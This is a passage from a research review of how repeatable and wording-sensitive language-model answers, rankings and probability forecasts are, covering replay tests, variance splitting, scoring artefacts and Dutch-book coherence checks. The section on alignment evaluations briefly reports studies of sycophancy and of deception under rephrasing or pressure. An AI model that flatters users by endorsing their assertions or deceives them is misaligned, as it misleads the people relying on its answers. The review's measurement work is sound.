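In the second campaign, the model ranked ten solutions at a time. At least 24 hours after the first run, Zhu and Zhang resent 100 byte-identical requests. The model returned the same ranking for 78 of them, short of the 99 they had required. Every request had succeeded, and the recorded model name and other metadata had not changed.

Agreement looks very different under other measures.

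| What has to match | Agreement in the same 100 replays |
|---|---|
| The full order of all ten solutions | 78 of 100 (78%) |
| The solution in first place | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| The order of each pair of solutions | 4,436 of 4,500 (98.6%) |

Ten solutions make 45 pairs, and reversing even one pair changes the ranking. If 1.4% of pairs reversed independently, only about 52% of the rankings would stay the same. More did because the 64 reversals all fell within 22 rankings. Half of those 22 differed only by a swap of two adjacent solutions.

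Which of the three agreement rates matters depends on how the ranking is used. Someone who keeps only the best solution needs the 95% figure, while someone who publishes the whole ranking needs the 78%. Choosing a figure after seeing the results is risky, because a researcher who wanted the model to pass could have quoted 98.6%. Zhu and Zhang had ruled out switching figures before they ran the test.

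### A day's wait, other providers and a busy server

Zhu and Zhang tested whether overnight drift explained the failed replay by running the same 100 requests five times on each of two days. Median agreement on the full ranking was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. Over five further days, the figures were 81.5% and 81.0%. Waiting overnight therefore added almost nothing to the disagreement already present within a day. Same-day agreement varied a little between days, from 78.0% to 82.5%, and the worst day could not have been identified from the records beforehand.

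The problem also appeared in models from several companies. Same-day agreement was 74% for a Mistral model, 77.5% for Qwen3.7-plus, 85% for GPT-4.1 and 88% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. These were small or older models, and the figures measure only repeatability, not which model produces the best rankings. Some providers return a "fingerprint" that identifies the system behind a reply, but it was little help in predicting whether replies would agree. OpenAI's fingerprint took 19 values in a day, and replies with matching fingerprints agreed slightly less often than replies with different ones. DeepSeek's rankings changed 12% of the time even though its fingerprint stayed the same.

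Running a model on one's own server helped while the server was quiet. With batch-invariant routines of the kind Thinking Machines Lab recommends, agreement was 98.7%, excluding malformed replies. It fell to 89.3% when the server handled eight other streams of requests at the same time, so disagreement rose more than eightfold. A busy server can therefore produce about as much instability as the shared services had, but this does not show that load was the cause there. The same general remedy had produced 1,000 identical replies about Feynman, yet it did not give exact repetition on this server even when the server was quiet.

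### Repeatable answers can still be inconsistent

An estimate can vary little between runs and still not be robust. In Andrews and Sarkar's *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), 95% of one model's answers were identical across five runs, but its forecasts contradicted one another, and averaging the runs helped only a little. *Latent Coherence* (2026) likewise found that some models' inconsistencies persisted under rewording.

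The same model can change both its answer and its probabilities when asked the identical question again. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) put 1,273 questions three times to each of 13 decision models, which return a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. The models gave the same answer in all three runs on 92.3% to 100% of questions. One model, Jev, gave the same answer on 98% of questions but the same probability for its answer on only 45%. Its probabilities moved by about 0.015 on average between two runs. A change that small can still matter. If a clinic accepts answers above 0.90 without review, an answer at 0.89 in one run and 0.91 in the next would be reviewed only the first time.

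Jev's answers to related questions can differ by much more than answers to a repeated question. In an example from *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026), Jev classified a question by the kind of answer it called for. Asked directly, it gave "distance" a probability of 0.83. Multiplying its probability for the broad category of numbers by its probability for distance within that category gave 0.71. The gap of 0.12 is about eight times the average change between runs that Freyer and colleagues measured, so repeat noise is unlikely to explain it, though this is one example on a different task.

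Another of the 13 models, Luna Decisions, gave exactly the same answers and probabilities each time, including wrong answers to 137 questions.

### Measure the noise before setting a threshold

Zhu and Zhang concluded that they had set both thresholds without knowing whether any model of this kind could meet them. A pilot of about a thousand calls, 2% of the attempts they eventually logged, would have exposed the problem. They recommend starting with a pilot that measures the noise floor and the typical gaps between the items to be compared. They then recommend simulating the planned check, which should pass a sound model at least 90% of the time and a degraded one at most 10%, before finalizing the metric and threshold.

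The requirement of 99 matching replays out of 100 shows why simulation is useful. A model with a true agreement rate of 80% would almost never pass, but even one with a rate of 99% would fail about 26% of the time if the replays are independent.

For a probability estimate, the pilot also determines how many repeats a rewording test needs. If single answers to the project question have a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference between two wordings has a standard error of 0.03 × √(2/n), where n is the number of runs per wording. With one run each, the standard error is 0.042, so a difference of 0.05 could easily be chance. With ten runs each, it is 0.013, and the same difference is strong evidence of an effect. It also makes sense to alternate the wordings, so that a busy server or an unannounced update affects both.

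When a test uses many wordings, researchers can subtract the noise, as Huang did before measuring how much answers varied between equivalent forms of a question. For example, if one answer to each of many wordings gives a standard deviation of 0.08, and repeats of a single wording give 0.05, the wording accounts for √(0.08² − 0.05²), or about 0.06.

If single answers are too noisy for the decision, researchers can use the average of several as the estimate. For rankings, Zhu and Zhang suggest adding up each item's positions over several runs. In their simulation, two combined rankings matched exactly 94% of the time with three runs each and 98% with five. The simulation models noise as swaps of neighbours in a ranking, so it probably overstates agreement when items are really tied. Researchers need to fix the number of runs in advance and keep every result, because repeating a question until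 two answers agree would make any model look stable.

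## Experiments with rewording and formatting

Rewording a question usually makes a model's answers vary more than repeating it word for word does. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), two answers from Qwen-3 8B to the same question about a common misconception differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was identical and 17.2% of the time when it was not. Rewording produced more disagreement than repetition in 11 of 12 settings. The measured size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers write the variants, score the answers and summarise the results.

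### Writing the variants and checking their meaning

Researchers often have a language model write the prompt variants. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) requires every variant to keep the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Adding "think step by step" breaks this rule because a change in the answer could come from the extra reasoning.

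The next step is to check that the variants mean the same thing. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts an edit if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes nothing that a reader needs to find that answer. A language model checked samples of every type of edit, and three experts also checked the riskiest types, such as typos and deleted words. Overall, 99.8% of the cases passed.

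A forecast has no known correct answer, so checking that two versions of a question match means looking for an outcome that would make "yes" right for one and wrong for the other. Context makes this harder. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the example of "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub", which don't match if the club is a sports club. Automatic similarity scores can miss such differences. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, had software replace medical terms with close matches, and one of the listed examples turns "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, into "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it.

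Model-written variants may also understate the problem. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to paraphrase their questions, and they note that this may standardise the language and make the questions easier.

Researchers need to run each variant several times to separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in outputs to differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a design with ten runs of one standard prompt and one run of each of 30 variants, which combine three tones with ten persona wordings.

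### Splitting the variance

Messing treats each answer as a sum of parts. For a single model at a fixed temperature, a simplified version is

answer = overall mean + question + wording + (question × wording) + run noise.

The wording part is the shift that a wording causes on every question, so it acts like a bias. The question × wording part is the shift specific to particular questions, which looks like instability. Suppose a model answers 0.70 and 0.40 to two questions. If a rewording lowers the answers to 0.60 and 0.30, the whole change belongs to the wording part. If it changes them to 0.60 and 0.50, the average stays at 0.55 and the whole change belongs to the question × wording part.

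If the parts are independent, their variances add, but averaging shrinks them at different rates. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.03 for wording, 0.08 for question × wording and 0.05 for run noise. The typical error from these three sources is then:

| Design | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 question, 1 wording, 1 run | 0.099 |
| 1 question, 1 wording, 100 runs | 0.086 |
| 1 question, 4 wordings, 1 run each | 0.049 |
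| 100 questions, 1 wording, 1 run | 0.031 |
| 10,000 questions, 1 wording, 1 run | 0.030 |
| 100 questions, 4 wordings, 1 run each | 0.016 |

Using four wordings improves a single estimate far more than repeating one wording a hundred times. Adding more questions hardly improves an average over many questions, because they all share the same wording. Researchers who ignore the effect of wording overstate the precision of their estimates. In Messing's applications to safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

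The published variance shares differ widely, but they measure different things. Messing attributes only 2.7% of the variance of the average score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, to all the wording terms combined. Shifts on individual questions mostly cancel in that average, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of individual right-or-wrong answers and report that harmless edits can account for up to half of a model's variance. Their edits also include typos and stray characters, and they ran each version once, so their share includes run noise and is an upper limit.

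Rewording can account for half of the variance even when it changes the answers to only a few questions. Suppose a model always answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and gets each of the other five right under half of the wordings. Its average accuracy is 97.5%, so the total variance is 0.975 × 0.025 = 0.0244. Variation across wordings on the five unstable questions contributes 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, or 51% of the total.

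The effect of wording can also depend on which model does the grading. Messing used three models as judges on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The wording of the judges' instructions alone accounted for under 0.5% of the variance, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%. Rewording made some judges stricter relative to others, and averaging over the judges largely hid this.

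### Four ways to summarise the results

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How much the average score varies between wordings | Opposite changes on different questions cancel |
| Flip rate | The share of questions on which the answer changes | It depends on how many questions are close calls |
| Worst case | The lowest score under any wording | It gets worse as researchers try more wordings |
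| Ranking change | How often the order of several models changes | Nearly tied models swap places easily |

Spread and flip rate can give opposite impressions of the same model. Suppose a model answers 12 questions under 12 wordings, and each wording causes an error on a different question. Accuracy is 92% under every wording, so the spread is zero, yet the model gets every question wrong under one of the wordings.

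Worst cases from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on how many wordings each study tried. If scores vary normally between wordings with standard deviation s, the expected gap between the best and worst score is about 1.1s with two wordings, 2.3s with five, 3.3s with 12 and 5.0s with 100. The share of questions whose answer changes at least once also grows with the number of wordings. A study that reports either figure should also report how many wordings it used.

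### From 76 points to smaller effects

Early experiments found large effects. Sclar and colleagues (2023, 2024) varied only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. Messing cites their largest result, a 76-point gap in accuracy between formats. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions instead. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), they evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million instances, and found that paraphrases changed both the scores and the ranking of the models. The same review cites a result in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and about 45 points more with its best.

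Romanou and colleagues tested newer models, though all of them date from 2025 or earlier. For each type of edit they recorded the largest drop from the original accuracy, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Typos and word spacing | Characters added around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49% | 1.87% | 1.56% | 0.38% |
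| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32% | 0.77% | 4.75% | 5.66% |
| Qwen-32b | 7.54% | 5.41% | 0.83% | 0.49% |
| Llama3.1-8b | 9.42% | 21.61% | 14.78% | 0.00% |

Ordinary paraphrasing did little harm to the models' average accuracy, except for GPT-5, which ran with almost no reasoning. Typos lowered every model's average accuracy. These averages don't show how many individual answers flipped. Small changes can also matter when comparing models, and a single type of edit changed the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

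*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) examined 132,000 prompt variations and found that prompts with higher average performance were also more stable under changes of style. This is probably partly because a score close to 100% has little room to vary.

### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions, the option labels (letters or numbers) and how the answer was requested. They first used standard automatic scoring. For multiple-choice questions, this compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and ignores its written reply. For some other questions, software extracts an answer in an expected format, so a correct reply in another format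 can be marked wrong. They then had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each reply was right, given the question and the correct answer.

Under automatic scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, its mean accuracy was 0.90 and the standard deviation was 0.005. The judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the scoring software already recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 under both methods.

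This is strong evidence that rigid scoring had exaggerated the problem, but some of the problem remains. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using the judge raised the correlation for the same four models only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the ranking still depended a lot on the template. Human annotators also checked all 12 replies to 50 questions from each benchmark. The 12 replies were all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. Correctness therefore changed at least once on 27% of all the questions and on nearly half of those from GPQA Diamond, although Hua and colleagues treat these figures as evidence of stability. Run noise probably explains a few of those changes, but rigid answer matching can't explain any, because people checked the replies.

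Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right, because a benchmark average may be very stable while many of the individual answers behind it are not. For someone who wants a model's estimate on one question, the stability of individual answers matters more.

The judge might also be sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 prompts for judges on six features, such as whether the instructions were commands and how they presented the grading criteria. No feature consistently increased agreement between different judges. This sensitivity probably had little effect on Hua and colleagues' results, because their judge only had to compare a reply with a known answer. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely changed their results on ARC-Challenge.

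Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (2026), separate a model's decision from the format of its answer. They had eight small open models sort 4,000 news items into four categories and reply in JSON, using four wordings of the instructions and running each three times. Llama-3-8B produced readable JSON 95% of the time with the original wording, but only 15% and 28% of the time with two of the paraphrases. Its choice of category stayed mostly the same. The rate for Mistral-7B stayed between 96% and 98% under all four wordings. A researcher who only needs the model's choice of category can repair the formatting afterwards, but the same paraphrase would cause failures in a company's software that needs valid JSON.

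### Numbers also change

Numeric estimates are a useful test of this dispute because the answers don't have to match an option or expected phrase. In the study of entity comparisons, Lehmann and colleagues also asked ten models for quantities such as the length of a river, using three wordings for each. They calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the three answers divided by their mean. It is 0 for identical answers and 0.41 for answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 km. The models answered without random sampling. Smaller models' answers varied more, but wording still affected answers somewhat at every size up to 32 billion parameters.

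These results could still be affected by the software that extracted the number from each reply. Lehmann and colleagues counted a missing number as zero, so if a model answers 1,000 km twice and the software finds no number in the third reply, the coefficient is 0.71, even though the model never gave a conflicting answer. When a reply contained several numbers, the software took the one closest to the truth, which could hide real variation. But missing numbers probably don't explain why smaller models varied more, because the failure rate didn't follow model size. It was 0.0% for the smallest OLMo2 model, 11.4% for the mid-sized Llama3-8B and 0.2% for Qwen3-32B.

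Some of the wordings also differ slightly in meaning. One question about stadiums asks for the seating capacity, and another asks how many spectators the stadium can accommodate, which could include standing room. A model that gives two different numbers may be right both times. This is less of a problem for questions about the lengths of rivers.

The evidence suggests that wording changes the estimates themselves, at least in small and mid-sized models. It is less clear how far this applies to probabilities, which a model usually can't recall as facts. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that probability estimates were mostly stable under ordinary paraphrase but changed when the same evidence appeared in a different order.

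The coefficient of variation is also a poor measure for probabilities. Answers of 0.02 and 0.04 have a coefficient of 0.33. If the questioner negates the question and the model answers 0.98 and 0.96, the coefficient falls to 0.01, although the disagreement is the same. Differences in log-odds avoid this problem.

### Clinical, opinion and alignment tests

Alkaeed tested clinical questions and found that models were more robust to substituted words than to rearranged sentences. In one example, a patient's symptoms pointed to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The model still gave that diagnosis when the vocabulary changed, though not in the required format, but it answered pulmonary edema when the sentence structure changed. The models included GPT-3.5, Llama3 and BioBERT, which are all old, so this is weak evidence about current systems.

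Opinion questions have no correct answer to keep a model's responses consistent. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, gave five models 200 such questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B were more sensitive. They conclude that alignment and reasoning design matter more than size, but a comparison of five models that differ in many ways can't really establish this. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared factual and subjective questions and found that robustness depended jointly on the model, the dataset, the type of question and the type of edit. A model's stability on factual questions is therefore a poor guide to its stability on opinion questions.

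Wording can also determine which models seem to have a particular political leaning. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to a political questionnaire in several languages. Only Mistral Large showed a reliable negative shift on the economic axis between Spanish and English with the official wording, but four of the five models did when the questionnaire was paraphrased.

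In several alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as people intend, rewording the prompt changes the size of an effect but not its direction. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever the user asserts. An assertive prompt raised the rate at which models chose the asserted answer by 42.5, 28.5 or 20.1 percentage points, depending on the prompt family. Individual cases were much less stable. In a small test in Twi, a language of Ghana, Qwen3-8B chose the endorsed answer in 34 of 48 cases under the original wording and in two of 48 under a paraphrase.

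Rewording had less effect in other evaluations. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) put models under five levels or kinds of pressure, with four wordings of each. The standard deviation between conditions, in log-odds, was 2.1 times that between wordings. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), changing the setting in which a model was supposedly working made a significant difference in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing. More capable models may also be less sensitive to rewording. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), a study of deception, found that strong models such as o4-mini almost always gave the same yes-or-no answer when a question was rephrased, while the answers of weaker models such as Llama-3.1 were closer to an even split.

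In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied why models often attend first to a person or animal in little danger when an object is about to be damaged. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol moves a girl out of ankle-deep water before it rescues a camera from it. The models' written reasoning often contained a rule such as "living beings come before property". When Li and colleagues neutralised that rule in the reasoning of three Qwen models, the models chose the person or animal 10 to 15 percentage points less often. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning did not have this effect.

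The reworded reasoning served as a *paraphrase control*, a harmless edit that shows how much any edit of similar size would change the answer. Without it, a sceptic could attribute the changed answers to the editing itself rather than to the missing rule. Experiments that swap names need the same control.

### Why small rewordings can matter

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give a mathematical account of how wording affects an answer. Each layer of a language model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and the later layers convert this into probabilities for the next token. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two wordings at the same layer, and let f(h) be the log probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates f near h₀ by a straight slope:

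f(h₁) − f(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀).

Here g is the gradient, a list of how steeply f rises as each number in the hidden state increases. The dot means we multiply matching entries and add the results. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this sum can't exceed the length of g times the distance between h₀ and h₁. A rewording can therefore have only a small effect if either that length or that distance is small.

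To illustrate the bound, suppose the hidden state has only two dimensions and g is (0.3, −0.1). A rewording that moves the hidden state by (0.6, −0.2) changes the log probability by 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20, the largest possible change for a move of that length. Another rewording could move the hidden state equally far, by (0.2, 0.6), and change the log probability by 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.

Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 models, using 12 prompt templates with the same meaning. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the templates' hidden states grew from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of distance and gradient still tended to rise, so the bound never became small enough to guarantee stable answers. They contrast this with an image classifier whose layers mostly bring pictures of the same class closer together. Typos moved the hidden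 state further than stray punctuation or spacing did, and paraphrases moved it least, which fits the accuracy losses that Romanou and colleagues found. When Liu and Chu forced the hidden states of two wordings to match at one layer, the model became less sensitive to the wording.

The account is plausible but incomplete. The bound limits how much an answer could change, but a large distance may have no effect, as the two-number example shows. The approximation is also reliable only over short distances, and 70 may not be short. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's states to length one before comparing them. Two states of length one can't be more than 2 apart, so the figure of 70 must come from unscaled states. Hidden states often get longer from layer to layer, which would increase the distance between wordings even if the model treated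 them as equally similar throughout. The forced-match experiment shows that wording acts partly through these states, but it doesn't explain why the distance between them grows. All 11 models were small, with at most four billion parameters.

### How a prompt can change a research finding

Economists and political scientists use language models to label texts, then run statistical analyses on the labels. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, tested how much the choice of prompt and model affects the results. They had five models label financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts with each model. The prompts differed in the reply format, the persona they assigned and whether they told the model to think carefully. For each combination of model and prompt, they estimated how the labels related to the company's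 share returns over the next one, five and ten days. The estimates varied across combinations in size, direction and statistical significance. They also varied in these ways when models labeled the topics of 10,000 bills from the US Congress.

High accuracy doesn't prevent this. When the labels are the outcome in a regression, the estimated effect equals the true effect plus the effect the same regression would estimate with the labelling errors as the outcome. The bias therefore comes from errors that differ systematically between the groups being compared, as with any decision-relative bias. Suppose 12% of Democratic bills and 10% of Republican bills concern health, a true difference of 2 points. One prompt wrongly adds 1% of all Democratic bills and 4% of all Republican bills to the health category. The measured shares are 13% and 14%, so the difference changes sign. A second prompt makes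 more errors, wrongly adding 4% of the bills from each party, but the measured difference is still 2 points.

Researchers can also abuse the freedom to choose a prompt. Messing cites a study by Baumann and colleagues in which 31% of hypotheses led to incorrect conclusions under different choices of model and prompt, even with state-of-the-art models. Someone who picked the model and prompt deliberately could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

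Ludwig and colleagues recommend labelling a small random sample by hand. The researcher runs the regression on the model's errors in that sample and subtracts the result from the original estimate. In simulations with 5,000 bills, 250 of them hand-labelled, this correction removed almost all of the bias for every model and prompt. The corrected estimates were also more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. After the correction, different prompts give the same answer on average, so a researcher gains little by searching for a favourable one. The method needs labels that someone can check, so it can't be used for forecasts of events that have not happened yet.

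## Forecasts tested for coherence and with irrelevant details

People use forecasts before anyone can score them, but they can often check whether the answers to related questions fit together. If a model gives one party a 60% chance of winning an election and each of its only two rivals 30%, the probabilities add up to 120%, so they can't all be right. A set of probabilities is *coherent* if it obeys the rules of probability.

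### Bets that win whatever happens

Suppose a model puts the chance that project X finishes before Y at 0.60 and the chance that it doesn't at 0.50. For each event, the model would pay a price equal to its probability for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. Someone who sells the model both tickets collects 1.10 and pays out 1, because exactly one of the two events must occur. The seller is certain to make a profit of 0.10 without knowing anything about the projects. A set of bets that guarantees a profit whatever happens is called a *Dutch book*.

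A theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937 states that a finite set of probabilities is coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against it. A set is coherent if at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes gives every event its stated probability. A Dutch book is a combination of bets, priced at the stated probabilities, that guarantees a profit. If a distribution fits the set, every bet costs exactly its expected payout, so any combination of bets has an expected profit of zero and can't win in every outcome. If no distribution fits, a Dutch book exists, so testers can find any contradiction in the set by searching over all possible bets.

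The profit grows with the stakes, so a fair comparison needs a limit on them. Andrews and Sarkar limit the total stake to one unit. If the stated probabilities of an event and its complement, p and q, sum to more than one, the best plan is to sell half a ticket on each. The seller collects (p + q)/2 and pays out 1/2, so the guaranteed profit is (p + q − 1)/2, or half the excess over one, which is 0.05 in the example. If the probabilities sum to less than one, buying half a ticket on each earns half the shortfall.

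When the probabilities given for an event and its negation conflict, the guaranteed profit is also the minimum size of the larger error. Andrews and Sarkar show that, for any set of events, the guaranteed profit equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest change to any one probability. For example, the nearest coherent pair to 0.60 and 0.50 is 0.55 and 0.45, which changes each by 0.05. A profit of 0.05 therefore means that at least one stated probability is wrong by 0.05 or more.

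### Ten rules for related forecasts

Fluri and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contradicted themselves on simple forecasting questions, but they used a different scale for each type of contradiction. Paleka and colleagues built on that work with ten rules and two measures that apply to all of them. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 from news articles, all of which had resolved by late August 2024. GPT-4o combined these into related sets, such as A, B, "A and B" and "A or B", and another model call removed sets that lacked the intended logical structure. Most of the language-model forecasters answered 5,000 sets, with each question asked separately.

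The table lists the rules, where p is the model's stated probability. The third column gives the share of sets from forecasting sites on which o1-mini broke the rule. The last two columns give the correlation, across forecasters, between the average violation and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (0 or 1). A positive correlation means less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

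| Rule | What it requires | o1-mini failures | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | p(A) = p(A reworded) | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | p(A) ≤ p(B) if A implies B | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | p(A and B) is no more than p(A) or p(B), and no less than p(A) + p(B) − 1 | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
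| Or | p(A or B) is no less than p(A) or p(B), and no more than their sum | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B but not A) | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given A and B) = p(A and B and C) | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | p(A) = p(A given B) × p(B) + p(A given not B) × p(not B) | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

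Their main measure, the arbitrage metric, is also a guaranteed profit, but in a market where prices respond to trades. A trader who moves the price of an event from f to p earns ln(p/f) if the event happens and ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)] if it doesn't. Suppose a model answers 0.70 to a question and 0.40 to a paraphrase. The trader does best by moving both prices to 0.555. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.232 on the first question and gains 0.327 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.394 on the first and loses 0.299 on the second. The profit is 0.095 in both cases. These amounts are differences in log score, so answering 0.555 twice would have scored better than answering 0.70 and 0.40, whether or not the event happened.

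The two profit measures can rank the same contradictions differently. If one model gives an event and its negation probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, and another gives them 0.89 and 0.01, both sums differ from one by 0.10. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 0.05 in both cases. The arbitrage metric is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second, because the second pair implies that the same unlikely event has a probability of both 11% and 1%. The gap between 11% and 1% matters a lot to an insurer but very little to someone choosing the likelier of two outcomes.

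The second measure, the frequentist metric, allows for noise. It is based on a hypothetical forecaster who runs a good simulation of the world 400 times and reports how often the event occurs. This forecaster's answers would vary a little by chance, so the metric measures how unusual the observed contradiction would be. For negation, if p and q are the probabilities given to an event and its negation, the metric divides the gap between p + q and one by √[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)], plus a small constant to avoid division by zero. Answers of 0.50 and 0.59 just pass, and answers of 0.50 and 0.60 fail. Paleka and colleagues set the threshold for the arbitrage metric at about the same point.

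The 400 simulations are an assumption, though. A given model's real noise floor may be much higher, so the wording may not have caused all of o1-mini's failures on paraphrases.

All the forecasters used models from 2024. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested handled mutually exclusive and nested outcomes correctly, and describes this ability as largely mature. Later tests with separate questions don't support such a general conclusion. Both results could be right if the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* saw the related outcomes in one prompt, which makes coherence much easier.

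### Fourteen questions about tomorrow's share price

Checking selected rules can miss a contradiction that appears only when several answers are combined. Andrews and Sarkar avoided this by using questions whose logical relations they knew completely. They chose two stocks on each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave a model the previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, without the company's name, and asked it to estimate the chance that the next day's return would fall in a given range.

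The researchers divided the possible returns into four ranges: below −1 standard deviation, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain events. The researchers asked the model about each event in a separate session. Including prompt variants and repeated runs, the study collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

Andrews and Sarkar solve a linear program to find the best bets against a set of answers. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i includes range j and 0 otherwise. A stake of bᵢ on event i earns bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) if the return lands in range j, and a negative stake is a bet against the event. The program finds the stakes that maximize total profit in the worst of the four ranges, subject to Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

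In one of their examples, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 for a return from −1 to 0, 0.3833 for a return from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 for a return from −1 to 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. The best plan is to buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell a third of one on the wide range. This brings in 0.8167/3 and costs 0.7833/3, for a profit of 0.0111. If the return lands between −1 and 1, the payout on one narrow ticket covers the payout owed on the wide one, and if it lands outside, no ticket pays.

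GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most coherent of the 15. Its guaranteed profit averaged 0.0021 and was at least 0.01 in six of the 100 cases. Rounding to four decimal places could explain at most 0.00005, so the model did contradict itself, but the average proves only that some answer in a typical set was off by a fifth of a percentage point. At the other extreme, Mistral Small 3.2 averaged 0.1994, so at least one of its 14 answers was typically wrong by about 20 points. The study also included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but it used each provider's default reasoning setting, so the ranking may not show what each model can do with more reasoning.

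Contradictions grew when questions had more logical connections. Adding 16 questions about two stocks together, such as whether both would fall sharply, raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024. But adding questions can never lower this profit, because it also adds possible bets. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of eight questions each. In some sets, four joint events added up exactly to one of the single events, while in others the joint events were spread across different single events. The profit was still higher in the sets where the events added up, by 0.0010 for questions about two stocks and 0.0021 for questions about two days.

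GPT-OSS-120B's answers became more coherent when it was given a summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range. They became much less coherent when it was told to count those frequencies and then adjust them by judgment. Naming the company also reduced coherence a little, and adding a news headline reduced it more.

The method works just as well for events whose outcomes are not yet known. Andrews and Sarkar asked about a stock's one-day return two, five and ten years after each date, assuming the stock still existed. The average guaranteed profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028.

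### Coffee, a phone battery and a gut feeling

Andrews and Sarkar also added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, placed between the returns and the question. They tested seven notes on GPT-OSS-120B:

| Subject | Text of the note | Could it be evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal detail | "I had coffee this morning, by the way." | No |
| Unrelated number | "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." | No |
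| Taste for risk | The requester loves gambling and finds this kind of forecast exciting | Hardly |
| Investment | The requester has about 10% of their savings in the company | Hardly |
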